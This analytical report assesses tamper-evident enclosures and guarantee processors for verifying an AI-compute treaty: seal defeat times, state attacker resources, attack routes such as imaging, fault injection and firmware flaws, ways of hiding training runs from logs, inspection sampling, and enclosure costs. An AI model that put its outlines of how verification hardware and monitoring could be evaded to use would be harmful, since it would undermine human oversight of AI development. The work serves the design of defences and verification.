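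People also rarely need to touch sealed nuclear material, whereas a fleet of 100,000 accelerators might have about 14 failures a day. The nearest nuclear parallel is Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where staff will seal transport casks before shipment and remove the seals on arrival, about once a day for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, this would be too great a burden for IAEA inspectors. The agency already lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both, and the goal of the Swedish work is to let them do both safely. Data centres would probably need something similar for replacing trays.

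Inspectors would also have to rely more on accelerator seals than they do on uranium seals. They can measure uranium again after a seal fails, but counting the accelerators after an enclosure fails won't show what those accelerators computed in the past. For that, inspectors would need other records, such as logs kept by devices that were still sealed.

Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but argue that breaking the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection would probably be difficult. Judging by the Los Alamos figures, the large number of accelerators would not be much protection by itself. At the median of 43 seconds each, one practised person could defeat ordinary seals on 4,000 trays, enough for 16,000 accelerators, in about 48 hours of work. Altering the electronics would take longer, and technicians would have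 to do all of this unseen by cameras or inspectors. Petrie and Aarne's argument therefore depends on that surveillance, or on an enclosure much better than an ordinary seal.

Such an enclosure may already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced defences than those on the market. If the rumours are true, the US might reasonably be more confident that a treaty enclosure is possible, and its engineers could start from better designs. But China could not base its security on American test results it wasn't allowed to see. To convince China, the US would have to hand over the design and samples to attack, which could reveal how the US protects its own weapons.

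## Could a state defeat the enclosure?

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can likely compromise the best enclosures available today, although the public literature suggests that these are very hard to get through. They find it difficult to estimate the marginal cost of compromising further devices once a state has a working method. For a treaty, that cost matters more than whether a break-in is possible at all. A method that takes a month per device would be good enough to steal a key but a poor way to hide a training run on 16,000 accelerators.

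### What a state has that a thief lacks

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into five levels. The scale comes from earlier work at RAND, an American research organisation, and gives each level a rough limit on the people, time and money for one operation.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
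| Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

At the top level, the specialists are years ahead of published research. RAND reserves this level for the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which could well include cheating on an AI treaty.

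The scale mostly describes outsiders trying to get in, so it understates the problem for a treaty. RAND's list of ways to get unauthorised physical access includes an armed break-in, evading the site's access controls and penetrating the hardware's own security. A state under inspection owns the building and employs the guards, so its only obstacles are the hardware's own security and any cameras and inspectors the treaty adds.

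The state would also have plenty of devices to practise on. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators might have about 14 ordinary failures a day, which would supply around 50 trays in four days unless inspectors took every failed tray away. The state could study these trays in the laboratories that chipmakers and intelligence agencies use to image and modify circuits.

Petrie and Aarne think a covert state operation could involve hundreds of specialists, and an open one could involve thousands. A company evading its own government's rules could trust only a few employees to keep quiet, though dozens took part when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years. Three hundred attackers would put in ten person-years of work in about 12 days.

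### Ways in, and the defence against each

| Route | Main defences | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or drilling through the wall | Mesh, radio sensing or a PUF | A very small hole or a careful repair |
| Imaging the device from outside | Radiation sensors, and keys that the device doesn't store | Secrets are exposed while the device uses them |
| Measuring power use, timing or radio emissions | Shielding, and encryption circuits that leak little | Small leaks may add up over years |
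| Disturbing the circuit with voltage, light or temperature | Sensors, repeated checks and duplicate processors | Disturbances too brief or local for the sensors |
| Entering through cooling or data openings | Closed cooling loops, porous barriers and encrypted links | No public test at an accelerator's full heat and data rate |
| Exploiting a firmware bug | Small, audited code and signed updates | One bug may work on every device |

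A defence against imaging may not protect the key while the device is rebuilding it from a PUF. During that time, the key travels along wires and sits in the processor's registers, where specialised laboratory equipment might read it. Petrie and Aarne consider using a PUF that can produce many keys, so that the device doesn't have to read the same information repeatedly. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the device needs the same key again to decrypt data it encrypted earlier. They also suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without destroying the PUF.

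Disturbing the circuit is dangerous mainly at startup, when the guarantee processor checks the signature on its firmware. A fault at the wrong moment can make it accept unapproved firmware. Designers can make the processor repeat the check. They can also run the same program on three processors and follow the majority, so that a fault in one doesn't change the result.

Even a perfect enclosure would not protect against most of the six kinds of attack in Petrie and Aarne's threat model. Only one is physical tampering. An owner could also exploit a firmware bug, find a workload that the rules misclassify, secretly link two clusters that should be separate, or steal the keys that authorise devices. The sixth kind is a weakness planted during design or manufacture.

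### The evidence that states can get in

Petrie and Aarne don't cite a case of a state opening a Level 4 device. They say that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and that it is a less established science whose defences are harder to verify formally. Cipher designers can estimate how many guesses the best known attack would need, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how many attempts it would take to get through a mesh.

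The experimental evidence is indirect. The Los Alamos team defeated every seal it studied, but most were much simpler than an enclosure. In Immler and colleagues' tests, the PUF failed to detect much of the damage after careful repairs, but another check still detected it. The 2025 attacks on server enclaves did not involve a tamper-resistant enclosure.

Other researchers also regard the problem as unsolved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND concluded that AI companies could not yet protect their models against the most capable attackers. Some of the experts it consulted claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to such attackers, while others thought that much more ordinary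 security would be enough against anyone.

RAND has since become more optimistic. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities, used to run finished models, that operators could build now with proven technologies and that should resist attacks by the most advanced states. But these facilities depend partly on restricting physical access, and they protect the operator's models from other states. Under a treaty, the operator may be the attacker, so the design is weak evidence about whether a sealed tray would resist the operator.

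According to Petrie and Aarne, whether a physical attack can be repeated across a fleet depends on how often it succeeds, what equipment it needs, and how much time and money each device takes. No public figures exist for any of these for a state attack on a Level 4 enclosure. Petrie and Aarne's judgement seems reasonable for one device, but without those figures it doesn't establish what would happen with 10,000.

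### One device or thousands

The number of devices a state has to breach depends on what it wants. Aarne and Petrie note that taking a powerful model out of the sealed system may require breaching only one device. A state might do this with its own model, to run it on unsealed chips where no rules apply. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A tray of four Rubin GPUs has up to 1,152 gigabytes of GPU memory, so one opened tray could hold the whole model.

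A state could break a rule on fine-tuning or deployment with a few devices, though doing so on a large scale would take more. Evading a limit on frontier training would take a large number. An H100 running at its full 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 54 days performs about 9 × 10²¹ operations. If inspectors know how fast each device can run, a false report from one H100 can hide less than a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation limit. Hiding 10²⁶ operations in 54 days would take more than 10,000 H100s.

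However, a limit on each model's total training may be easier to evade, because the operation log travels with the data. Suppose one group of honest accelerators trains a model for 9 × 10²⁵ operations and sends it to a breached device. The device deletes the log and passes the model to another group that has just restarted with its counts at zero. The second group trains the model for another 9 × 10²⁵. Each group's log stays below the limit, but the model has been trained for 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A network card that handles 100 gigabytes per second could pass on 810 gigabytes in about eight seconds.

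To catch a state exploiting a breached tray, inspectors would have to compare records across the fleet and account for every large transfer into and out of each device. Without that comparison, breaching one tray could help the state as much as breaching thousands.

### Containing a breach

If each device signs reports with its own key, a state that extracts one key can forge reports only for that device, while a shared key would let it forge reports for its whole fleet. RAND similarly recommends that AI companies encrypt each compartment of their most valuable research with a separate key, so that an intruder in one compartment can't read the others.

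Some keys, such as the session keys that accelerators in a cluster share, still affect many devices. The keys that approve firmware updates affect the entire fleet, so Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from several parties for each update. If an update needs three of five signatures, for example, stealing one party's key isn't enough to install false firmware.

Once inspectors discover a breach, they can revoke the device's key. They then stop accepting its reports, and the other guarantee processors stop sending it session keys, so it can no longer join a cluster of sealed accelerators. But revocation can't recover a stolen model, and a state that had removed the guarantees from 10,000 accelerators could still connect them to each other.

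A firmware flaw needs a repair as well as revocation. Under a treaty that only verifies past use, each report can include the device's firmware version, and inspectors can reject reports from versions with known flaws. Under a treaty that enforces rules, the owner might refuse to install the repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators could need a regularly renewed licence to keep running, and that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version allowed.

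With three-month licences, an owner could delay a repair for up to three months, long enough for a large training run. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make more work for operators. If the device counts processor cycles instead of using a secure clock, an owner could leave it idle and save up running time for later. Licences also depend on the guarantee processor, so they won't stop a state that has already bypassed it.

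### What an attack might cost

Since the real costs are unknown, the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a state spends $100 million developing a physical attack, which would pay 250 specialists $200,000 a year for two years. It then spends $10,000 on each accelerator. For *n* accelerators, the total is:

cost = $100 million + *n* × $10,000

Breaching 10,000 accelerators would cost $200 million, or $20,000 each. This is a fifth of RAND's budget for a top-priority state operation.

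The state could instead obtain accelerators that were never sealed. Aarne and Petrie discuss secret manufacture and stockpiles of chips without guarantees. Smuggling is also realistic, since they report that it became widespread and replaced legal workarounds after the US tightened its export controls in October 2023. Suppose each unsealed accelerator costs $40,000 to obtain and hide.

The last column of the table assumes that the $100 million of research instead finds a firmware flaw that the state can exploit for $10 per accelerator.

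| Accelerators | Physical attack | Unsealed chips | Firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $110 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| 100,000 | $1.1 billion | $4 billion | $101 million |

The physical attack becomes cheaper than buying unsealed chips at about 3,300 accelerators ($100 million divided by the $30,000 difference in cost per accelerator). Below that number, a stronger enclosure wouldn't make cheating more expensive, because unsealed chips would already be the cheaper option. Effort would be better spent on finding hidden chips.

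The estimate for the physical attack also assumes that every attempt works. Suppose half of them fail, and each failure destroys an accelerator worth $40,000. For each success, the state then needs an average of two attempts, which together cost $20,000, and loses one accelerator. Each success therefore costs $60,000, and 10,000 of them cost $700 million including the research. Unsealed chips would then be much cheaper, so a tamper response that works only half the time could be worth having, at least against an attack like this one. The state would also have to explain 10,000 dead accelerators, about as many as would normally fail over two years in a fleet of 100,000.

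A firmware flaw is much worse for the treaty than a way to open the enclosure, because the state pays for the research once and can then exploit each further accelerator at almost no cost. Using the flaw is also faster. If 25 teams each open one tray of four accelerators a day, they need 100 days to breach 10,000 accelerators, while loading a file onto the same number might take a day. Once an enclosure is reasonably hard to open, simplifying and checking the guarantee processor's code may therefore be more useful than strengthening the enclosure further.

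Replacing the design regularly would also help, since the state would have to pay for much of the research again. RAND recommends short, planned lifetimes for hardware in the most sensitive environments, partly for this reason.

### Whether the cost would deter a state

Petrie and Aarne argue that an imperfect enclosure is good enough if it makes circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations less worthwhile through surprise inspections. The example is unfortunate because the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

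On the other hand, a state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating may be willing to pay almost any price. Aarne and Petrie's model of a treaty between two powers helps to show when this would happen. They give the treaty a value of 1 to each side, and they give both losing an AI race and a catastrophe a value of 0. The expected value of being the first to cheat is:

*W* × (1 − *D*) × *p*

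*W* is the value of winning the race, *D* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The treaty is stable if *W* × (1 − *D*) × *p* is below 1. Aarne and Petrie consider *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1 reasonable for illustration. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.74. If *W* is 2, with the same *D*, the threshold falls to 0.56.

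The model leaves out the cost of the attack, but including it would make little difference. If the treaty were worth $1 trillion to a state, a $200 million attack would reduce the value of cheating by only 0.0002. The enclosure deters the state mainly by lowering *p*. Breaching accelerators one tray at a time gives the rival months to notice and respond. If that keeps *p* at 0.6, cheating is worth 0.81 and the state does better to comply. A firmware flaw that frees the whole fleet in a day might raise *p* to 0.9, which would make cheating worth about 1.2.

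Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous under treaties that enforce rules through the chips, because the rival's accelerators would still be restricted. If the treaty only verifies compliance, the rival can abandon the limits as soon as it detects the cheating, which reduces the cheater's lead. But the resulting race could be faster and more dangerous, since both sides would have many unrestricted accelerators ready to use.

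These results depend heavily on guesses about *W* and *D*. The model also treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, although most states would probably prefer defeat. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that correcting this could make cheating somewhat more tempting, because losing the race would then have some value.

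## Would inspections catch tampering, and could rivals trust the same device?

Random inspections would very likely catch a state that had altered thousands of devices, but would very likely miss one that had altered ten. They also depend on both sides having trusted the devices to begin with. The inspecting side may fear that the host (the state that owns the data centres) built a weakness into the devices, and the host may fear that its rival built in a way to spy on its data centres or switch them off.

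### How many devices to inspect

Suppose the host has altered a share *f* of a large fleet, and inspectors examine *n* devices chosen at random. If they examine an altered device, they recognise the tampering with probability *d*. Each inspection then has a chance *fd* of exposing an altered device, and all *n* inspections fail with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered device is therefore:

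1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 300 inspections in a fleet of 100,000.

| Altered devices | *f* | *d* | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1 | 3% |

A state would need more than 10,000 H100s to complete a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations within 54 days. With one accelerator per enclosure, it would have to tamper with at least 10% of the devices in a fleet of 100,000, so inspectors would probably catch it even if they recognised only one altered device in ten. In a fleet of a million, the same violation would involve about 1% of devices, and 300 inspections would still have a 95% chance of catching it if inspectors never missed tampering.

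Sampling is poorly suited to catching small violations. Even inspectors who never missed an altered device would need to examine about 26,000 of the 100,000 devices to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered ones, and ten are more than enough to steal a powerful model. The parties would therefore also rely on intelligence agencies, which Aarne and Petrie expect to look for signs such as an adversary's AI researchers suddenly changing their behaviour.

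The formula also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of recognising the tampering on each device. In practice, a state would probably use the same method on all of them. If there is a 50% chance that the method leaves no trace inspectors can find, the chance of detecting tampering when 1,000 devices are altered falls from 78% to about 48%, and no number of inspections could raise it above 50%. The Los Alamos team's success in defeating seals makes such a method a serious possibility.

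Inspectors may also find damage on devices that nobody tampered with. If 1% of untampered devices had scratches or odd readings, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. That is about how many altered devices the sample would contain if the host had altered 1% of the fleet. One suspicious device would therefore justify further inspection but not an accusation.

The two sides also have to agree on who picks the sample. If the host picks, it can avoid the altered devices. If the inspectors pick, the host may suspect them of targeting its most secret machines. They can avoid both problems by picking together. Each side chooses a secret number and gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which commits it to that number without revealing it. They then reveal the numbers and add them up. With 100,000 registered devices, 61,204 and 72,950 add up to 134,154, and subtracting 100,000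 selects device 34,154. (Real numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could discover them by testing every possibility against the fingerprint.)

### Lost devices and convenient repairs

Sampling fails if the host can keep altered devices away from inspectors. Aarne and Petrie call one version of this the "missing chips problem", in which a government makes some chips disappear and can plausibly explain the loss as an accident.

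A host that had altered 1,000 devices in a fleet of 100,000 could report them as broken and remove them before the inspectors arrived. The extra reports might not stand out among the fleet's thousands of real failures a year. The remaining devices would all be unaltered, so inspectors would find no tampering however many they sampled.

Inspectors should therefore draw the sample from the registry of all devices, including broken ones, and require the host to produce each selected device. Some excuses for not producing a device would be genuine. At a failure rate of 5% a year, about 0.3 devices in a sample of 300 would have failed during the previous week. A host hiding 1,000 altered devices would need about three such excuses at once, while an honest host would need three or more only about 0.3% of the time.

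Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also propose that each device record when it was switched off and that its owner explain any gaps. This would make it harder to tamper with a device secretly, although an intruder who got inside might be able to edit the record. If a treaty uses operating licences, the other parties could refuse to license a missing device, which would stop it from running as long as its security guarantees were intact.

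A host could also use repairs to hide tampering. It could open a tray, use it in a forbidden training run, break one of its chips and send the tray for supervised repair. Once the workshop had resealed the tray, later inspections would find nothing wrong. Inspectors could catch this by examining every tray before its repair, but at 14 failures a day, they would have to do about 5,000 examinations a year, more than the 3,600 needed for monthly samples of 300.

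### What each side fears

The number of inspections depends on politics as well as statistics. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish a test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. An article in War on the Rocks uses this dispute as a warning for AI.

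Reports can reveal secrets even without visitors. According to the same article, a series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. The article therefore proposes that systems separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what the other side collected and kept. It calls this "filterability" and acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would work against a state.

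The host may also fear sabotage. Petrie and Aarne describe hidden flaws that would disable accelerators at a set time or when sent a signal. Other flaws could introduce small, unpredictable errors that slow AI development without an obvious cause, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges.

The inspecting side has the opposite worry, that a host who helps design the device could leave itself a way in. For example, the host could choose an enclosure material that lets a particular laser through, or place two wires so that a signal in one disturbs the other under certain conditions. Petrie and Aarne think it may be very difficult to be confident that a device has no such weaknesses.

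### China's challenge to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced accelerator for the Chinese market, and asked for an explanation and supporting documents (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator also noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have built-in tracking.

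Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain such features and argues that hostile actors could exploit any backdoor or kill switch. It gives the example of the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

The denial doesn't seem to have reassured Beijing. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had discouraged firms from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work. Beijing may also have wanted to help its own chipmakers. But even a sincere denial could not have settled the matter, because outsiders couldn't check the design.

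Later events made the concern about tracking look more reasonable. In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, a chip-monitoring tool that can also show which country the chips are in. In late November 2026, the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Customers know about this software, so it is not evidence of a hidden off switch in the H20.

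The Senate's version of the annual US defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though Congress was still negotiating the final text in November. The act would require a way to locate chips but not a way to disable them. Bill Foster, one of its House sponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip check for a valid licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

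A treaty device would openly include some of what the Chinese regulator objected to. If it only verified compliance, the host would know what the device was reporting and could refuse to report, though refusing would provoke a political reaction. If it enforced rules, it would need some way to stop the accelerator. A state with China's concerns should find the verification version much easier to accept. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure would apply to a treaty device, but its objection to secret backdoors would not apply to a mechanism that both sides had examined.

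### Open designs and closed accelerators

The most direct way to help rivals trust the same device is to let both sides read its design. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from existing open security-chip projects, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. States would then review the design together and ask for a reason for every choice, which would make it harder for one of them to hide a weakness in it.

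Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some of the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. Its regular layout may make unexpected parts easier to spot in a scan. The parties could also load different arrangements that do the same job, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which circuits to target.

However, publishing a design doesn't quickly settle suspicions about it. The US government published the DES encryption method in the 1970s, after the National Security Agency had helped shape it. Outsiders took well over a decade to work out that the agency's changes to DES's internal tables had strengthened it against an important attack.

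Accelerators are harder to check because their makers keep the designs secret. Petrie and Aarne would treat the accelerator as a black box. Data and instructions could reach it only through the guarantee processor, which would recompute a random sample of its results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor as fast as one unit could recheck about one result in 192. If the accelerator gave 1,000 false results, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

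This kind of check can show that the accelerator did the work its owner declared, but it can't rule out something harmful hidden inside. A chip with a hidden timer set to disable it in two years would pass every check until then. The guarantee processor might block a remote shutdown signal, but the timer would work without one.

The host could avoid this risk by using its own accelerators. China may do so anyway, since Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero in August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But a closed chip made by the host might contain a hidden connection that bypassed the guarantee processor. Inspectors could scan samples for one, but would have no published plans to compare the scans with.

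### Does publishing the enclosure's design help attackers?

Having the plans would probably help an attacker, who could build copies to practise on and choose a route through the enclosure wall before touching a real device.

Aarne and Petrie consider a similar objection to publishing the procedures for overseeing production. They reply that the main attackers are the treaty's own members, who would presumably know the procedures anyway, so publication mostly helps independent researchers find flaws. The same reasoning applies to the enclosure, since member states are unlikely to accept one they aren't allowed to understand. It doesn't apply to thieves or to states outside the treaty, who might learn the design only from its publication.

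A reasonable compromise would be to share the full design with every member and with independent testers, but not with the public. The enclosure's security should depend on secrets that differ between devices, such as the irregularities that a PUF measures. Inspectors could also keep some of their test methods secret, so that a host could not be sure what they would detect. The host would object to unknown instruments in its data centre, but might accept them in a neutral laboratory if the selected devices had first erased their data.

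### Building and destroying devices together

A good design is not enough if someone can alter it at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight, mainly for the guarantee processor:

1. The factory's machines make only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change.
2. Cameras and staff from each major bloc watch the production line.
3. Finished chips go to randomly chosen laboratories, which a different party runs.
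4. Specialists test about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly, and take detailed images of the chips in some of them.
5. Each customer receives a random selection of the devices.

If a saboteur slips in 1,000 flawed devices, testing one in every 1,000 devices gives a 63% chance of selecting at least one flawed device. (Aarne and Petrie describe this in a footnote as the chance of selecting none, but their formula gives the chance of selecting at least one.) Testing three in every 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the tests always recognise the flaw, which is optimistic for a subtle change to a chip.

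Random delivery limits the damage from flaws that inspections miss. If a state planted 1,000 flawed devices among a million and bought 100,000 devices, it would receive about 100 flawed ones. Those would be too few to hide a large training run but enough to steal a model.

Destroying samples to check them against the plans also won't reveal a weakness in the approved design, because every device will have it and every scan will match. Factory checks therefore can't replace a review of the design.

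### Processors from several makers

Each bloc could supply its own processor, so the two would not have to agree on one they both trust. Both processors would run the same checks, and the device would accept a result only if both produced it. A false report would then require a flaw in both. But this would give each bloc the kind of off switch the host fears, because either could halt the device by making its own processor return a different result.

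With three processors and a two-thirds majority, no single maker could falsify a result or stop the device. The blocs would have to find a third maker that neither expected to side with the other. They would still need a mutually trusted enclosure to protect the circuit that compares the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's accelerators, which would give each bloc a strong reason to make them hard to open. This seems promising for tamper-evident enclosures, because a passive wall gives its maker few ways to interfere with the accelerators inside. It would be much harder to accept for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which could destroy the host's accelerators. They rule it out for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there could let the maker restrict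 the host's chips.

### Updates that need several signatures

A software update could make a trusted device untrustworthy. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require at least *k* of *n* parties to sign an update before the device installs it. The device checks each signature against a stored list of public keys and counts each party only once.

If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five parties and *k* = 3, three must refuse, because two refusals would still leave three signatures. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) A state that fears hostile updates will want *k* = *n*, which gives every party a veto. But any party could then block an urgent repair, perhaps because it was secretly exploiting the flaw.

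For treaties that enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie would make each software version expire and have the device lock if nobody had renewed that version. A smaller group could extend the old version, so that one party couldn't shut everything down by refusing to sign a new one. The table shows the tradeoff for three parties.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could secretly keep using the old rules | Who could force a shutdown by refusing |
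|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one party | All three together |
| 2 | Any two together | Any two together |
| 3 | Only all three together | Any one party |

Each party could prevent secret extensions by keeping its signing key in a protected device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Accelerators could also report which version they were running, but a state could again claim to have lost some of them.

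A treaty that only verifies compliance avoids most of this. Owners could install updates when they chose, and nobody would need the power to shut down a rival's accelerators. The parties would still have to examine every update carefully, because even with enough signatures, one party could hide a flaw in code that all of them approve.

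## What would enclosures cost at data-centre scale?

Sealing AI accelerators in trays of four might add about $2,300 per accelerator over four years, or roughly 4.5% of the data centre's cost. Less than a quarter of this would pay for the enclosure itself. Most of the rest would go on spare trays, supervised repairs and lost performance. The estimate is rough and rests mainly on assumptions, because the flexHEG reports don't give a cost per accelerator. Some changes to the design would make the total several times higher.

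### Published figures and targets

In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues saw no major reason to expect a high marginal cost for enclosures, but said it would depend on the design. They also described a prototype flexHEG that a team was building from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. Most of that would pay for the AI processor, leaving less than $2,500 for everything else, but the team didn't intend the prototype to meet all the security requirements.

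Other sources are vaguer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that extra physical security could be expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises policy proposals for relying on hardware mechanisms without assessing their cost. It also points out that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

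Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could accept a flexHEG system that increased costs by 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if it had high-level support. These rough limits cover the whole system, including the guarantee processor. They are targets for designers, not predictions of what an enclosure would cost.

One way to judge these limits is by how long they would delay a developer. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If each accelerator costs 5% more, a developer with a fixed budget can buy about 5% fewer, which is equivalent to losing 13 days of growth at that rate. A 20% increase is equivalent to losing about seven weeks. This would matter most to a state whose rival didn't bear the same cost.

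### Why terminal and HSM prices don't settle the question

Payment terminals typically cost a few hundred dollars, while hardware security modules cost several thousand to tens of thousands. Both detect tampering and erase their keys, so the number sold probably accounts for much of the price difference.

Suppose a device costs $20 million to develop and certify. A company that sells 5,000 of them has to recover $4,000 on each, but one that sells 5 million has to recover only $4. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need 25,000 tray enclosures, so the same development cost would add $800 per tray, or $200 per accelerator. The addition would be negligible if the cost were spread across all the world's accelerators. This is a good reason to use one design in many data centres, although each new generation of trays might need changes.

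Neither price can be scaled directly to a tray. Scaling an HSM's price by surface area gives too high an estimate, because the price also covers the processor, software and support, which don't grow with the size of the enclosure. A tray has about 16 times the surface area of an HSM card, so a $10,000 HSM would imply an enclosure price of $160,000, about as much as the accelerators inside. Scaling up a terminal's price would give too low an estimate, because its sensors protect only a few small parts that produce little heat, and they only have to resist criminals.

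The simplest tamper sensors are cheap. Big Build Technology, a reseller, lists the *Hewlett Packard Enterprise 864279-B21 Chassis Intrusion Detection Kit* at £103.41 including tax. The kit detects when someone opens a server's case, but it has no mesh to detect drilling, so a treaty enclosure would cost at least this much.

### An estimate for one sealed tray

Suppose a data centre costs $50,000 per accelerator, of which $40,000 pays for the accelerator and its share of the tray. These figures are plausible for recent hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in mid-2025, or about $31,250 each, excluding the building and much of the other equipment.

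The table assumes that each enclosure is tamper-evident and holds four accelerators, that 5% of accelerators fail each year, and that the data centre uses them for four years.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure hardware | $2,000 per tray | $500 |
| Installation at the factory | $200 per tray | $50 |
| Lost performance | 1% | $500 |
| Spare trays | Each failed tray is away for 30 days | $660 |
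| Supervised repairs | $2,000 each | $400 |
| Inspections | 300 a month for 100,000 accelerators, at $1,000 each | $140 |
| False alarms | 1% of trays a year, at $2,000 each | $20 |
| **Total** | | **$2,270** |

The hardware figure is a guess that has to cover the mesh, the sensors and a way to get coolant or heat through the wall. The lost performance comes from encryption and any slowdown from hotter chips, and would be smaller with accelerators that have fast encryption circuits.

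The cost of spares depends on how many accelerators leave with each failed one. If an enclosure holds *n* accelerators, each fails at a rate of *r* per year, and a repair takes *t* days, the number of spares needed for each working accelerator is:

spares = *n* × *r* × *t* ÷ 365

For a tray of four, this is 4 × 0.05 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 1.6%. At $40,000 each, the spares cost about $660 per working accelerator. Ordinary data centres keep spares too, so not all of this is an extra cost. In a calculator from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, idle spares make up 0.62% of the cost of a cluster of 5,184 GPUs. Subtracting a similar share would reduce the estimate by about $250.

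The draft treaty could slow repairs because it would require at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within a country. If that rule applied to trips to a repair workshop, the notice period would account for about $310 of the cost of spares per accelerator, or $31 million for 100,000 accelerators. A workshop inside the data centre might avoid the delay. The draft would also count broken chips as working until the treaty's oversight body had arranged to certify their destruction, so inspectors would have to supervise the disposal of failed parts as well as the repairs.

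The parties could avoid supervised repairs by scrapping every tray that had a failure. Each tray position in the rack would have an average of 0.8 failures over four years, each wasting three good accelerators. Full-price replacements would cost $24,000 per accelerator, nearly half the cost of the data centre. Leaving failed trays in place would be much cheaper if the other three accelerators kept working. The data centre would then lose about 10% of its capacity on average over that time.

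### One rack, one data centre and the world

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The table uses the same cost per accelerator at each scale and compares it with Petrie and Aarne's limits.

| | One accelerator | Rack of 72 | Data centre of 100,000 | World fleet of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
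| Data-centre cost | $50,000 | $3.6 million | $5 billion | $1.01 trillion |
| 1% limit | $500 | $36,000 | $50 million | $10 billion |
| 2% limit | $1,000 | $72,000 | $100 million | $20 billion |
| 5% limit | $2,500 | $180,000 | $250 million | $51 billion |
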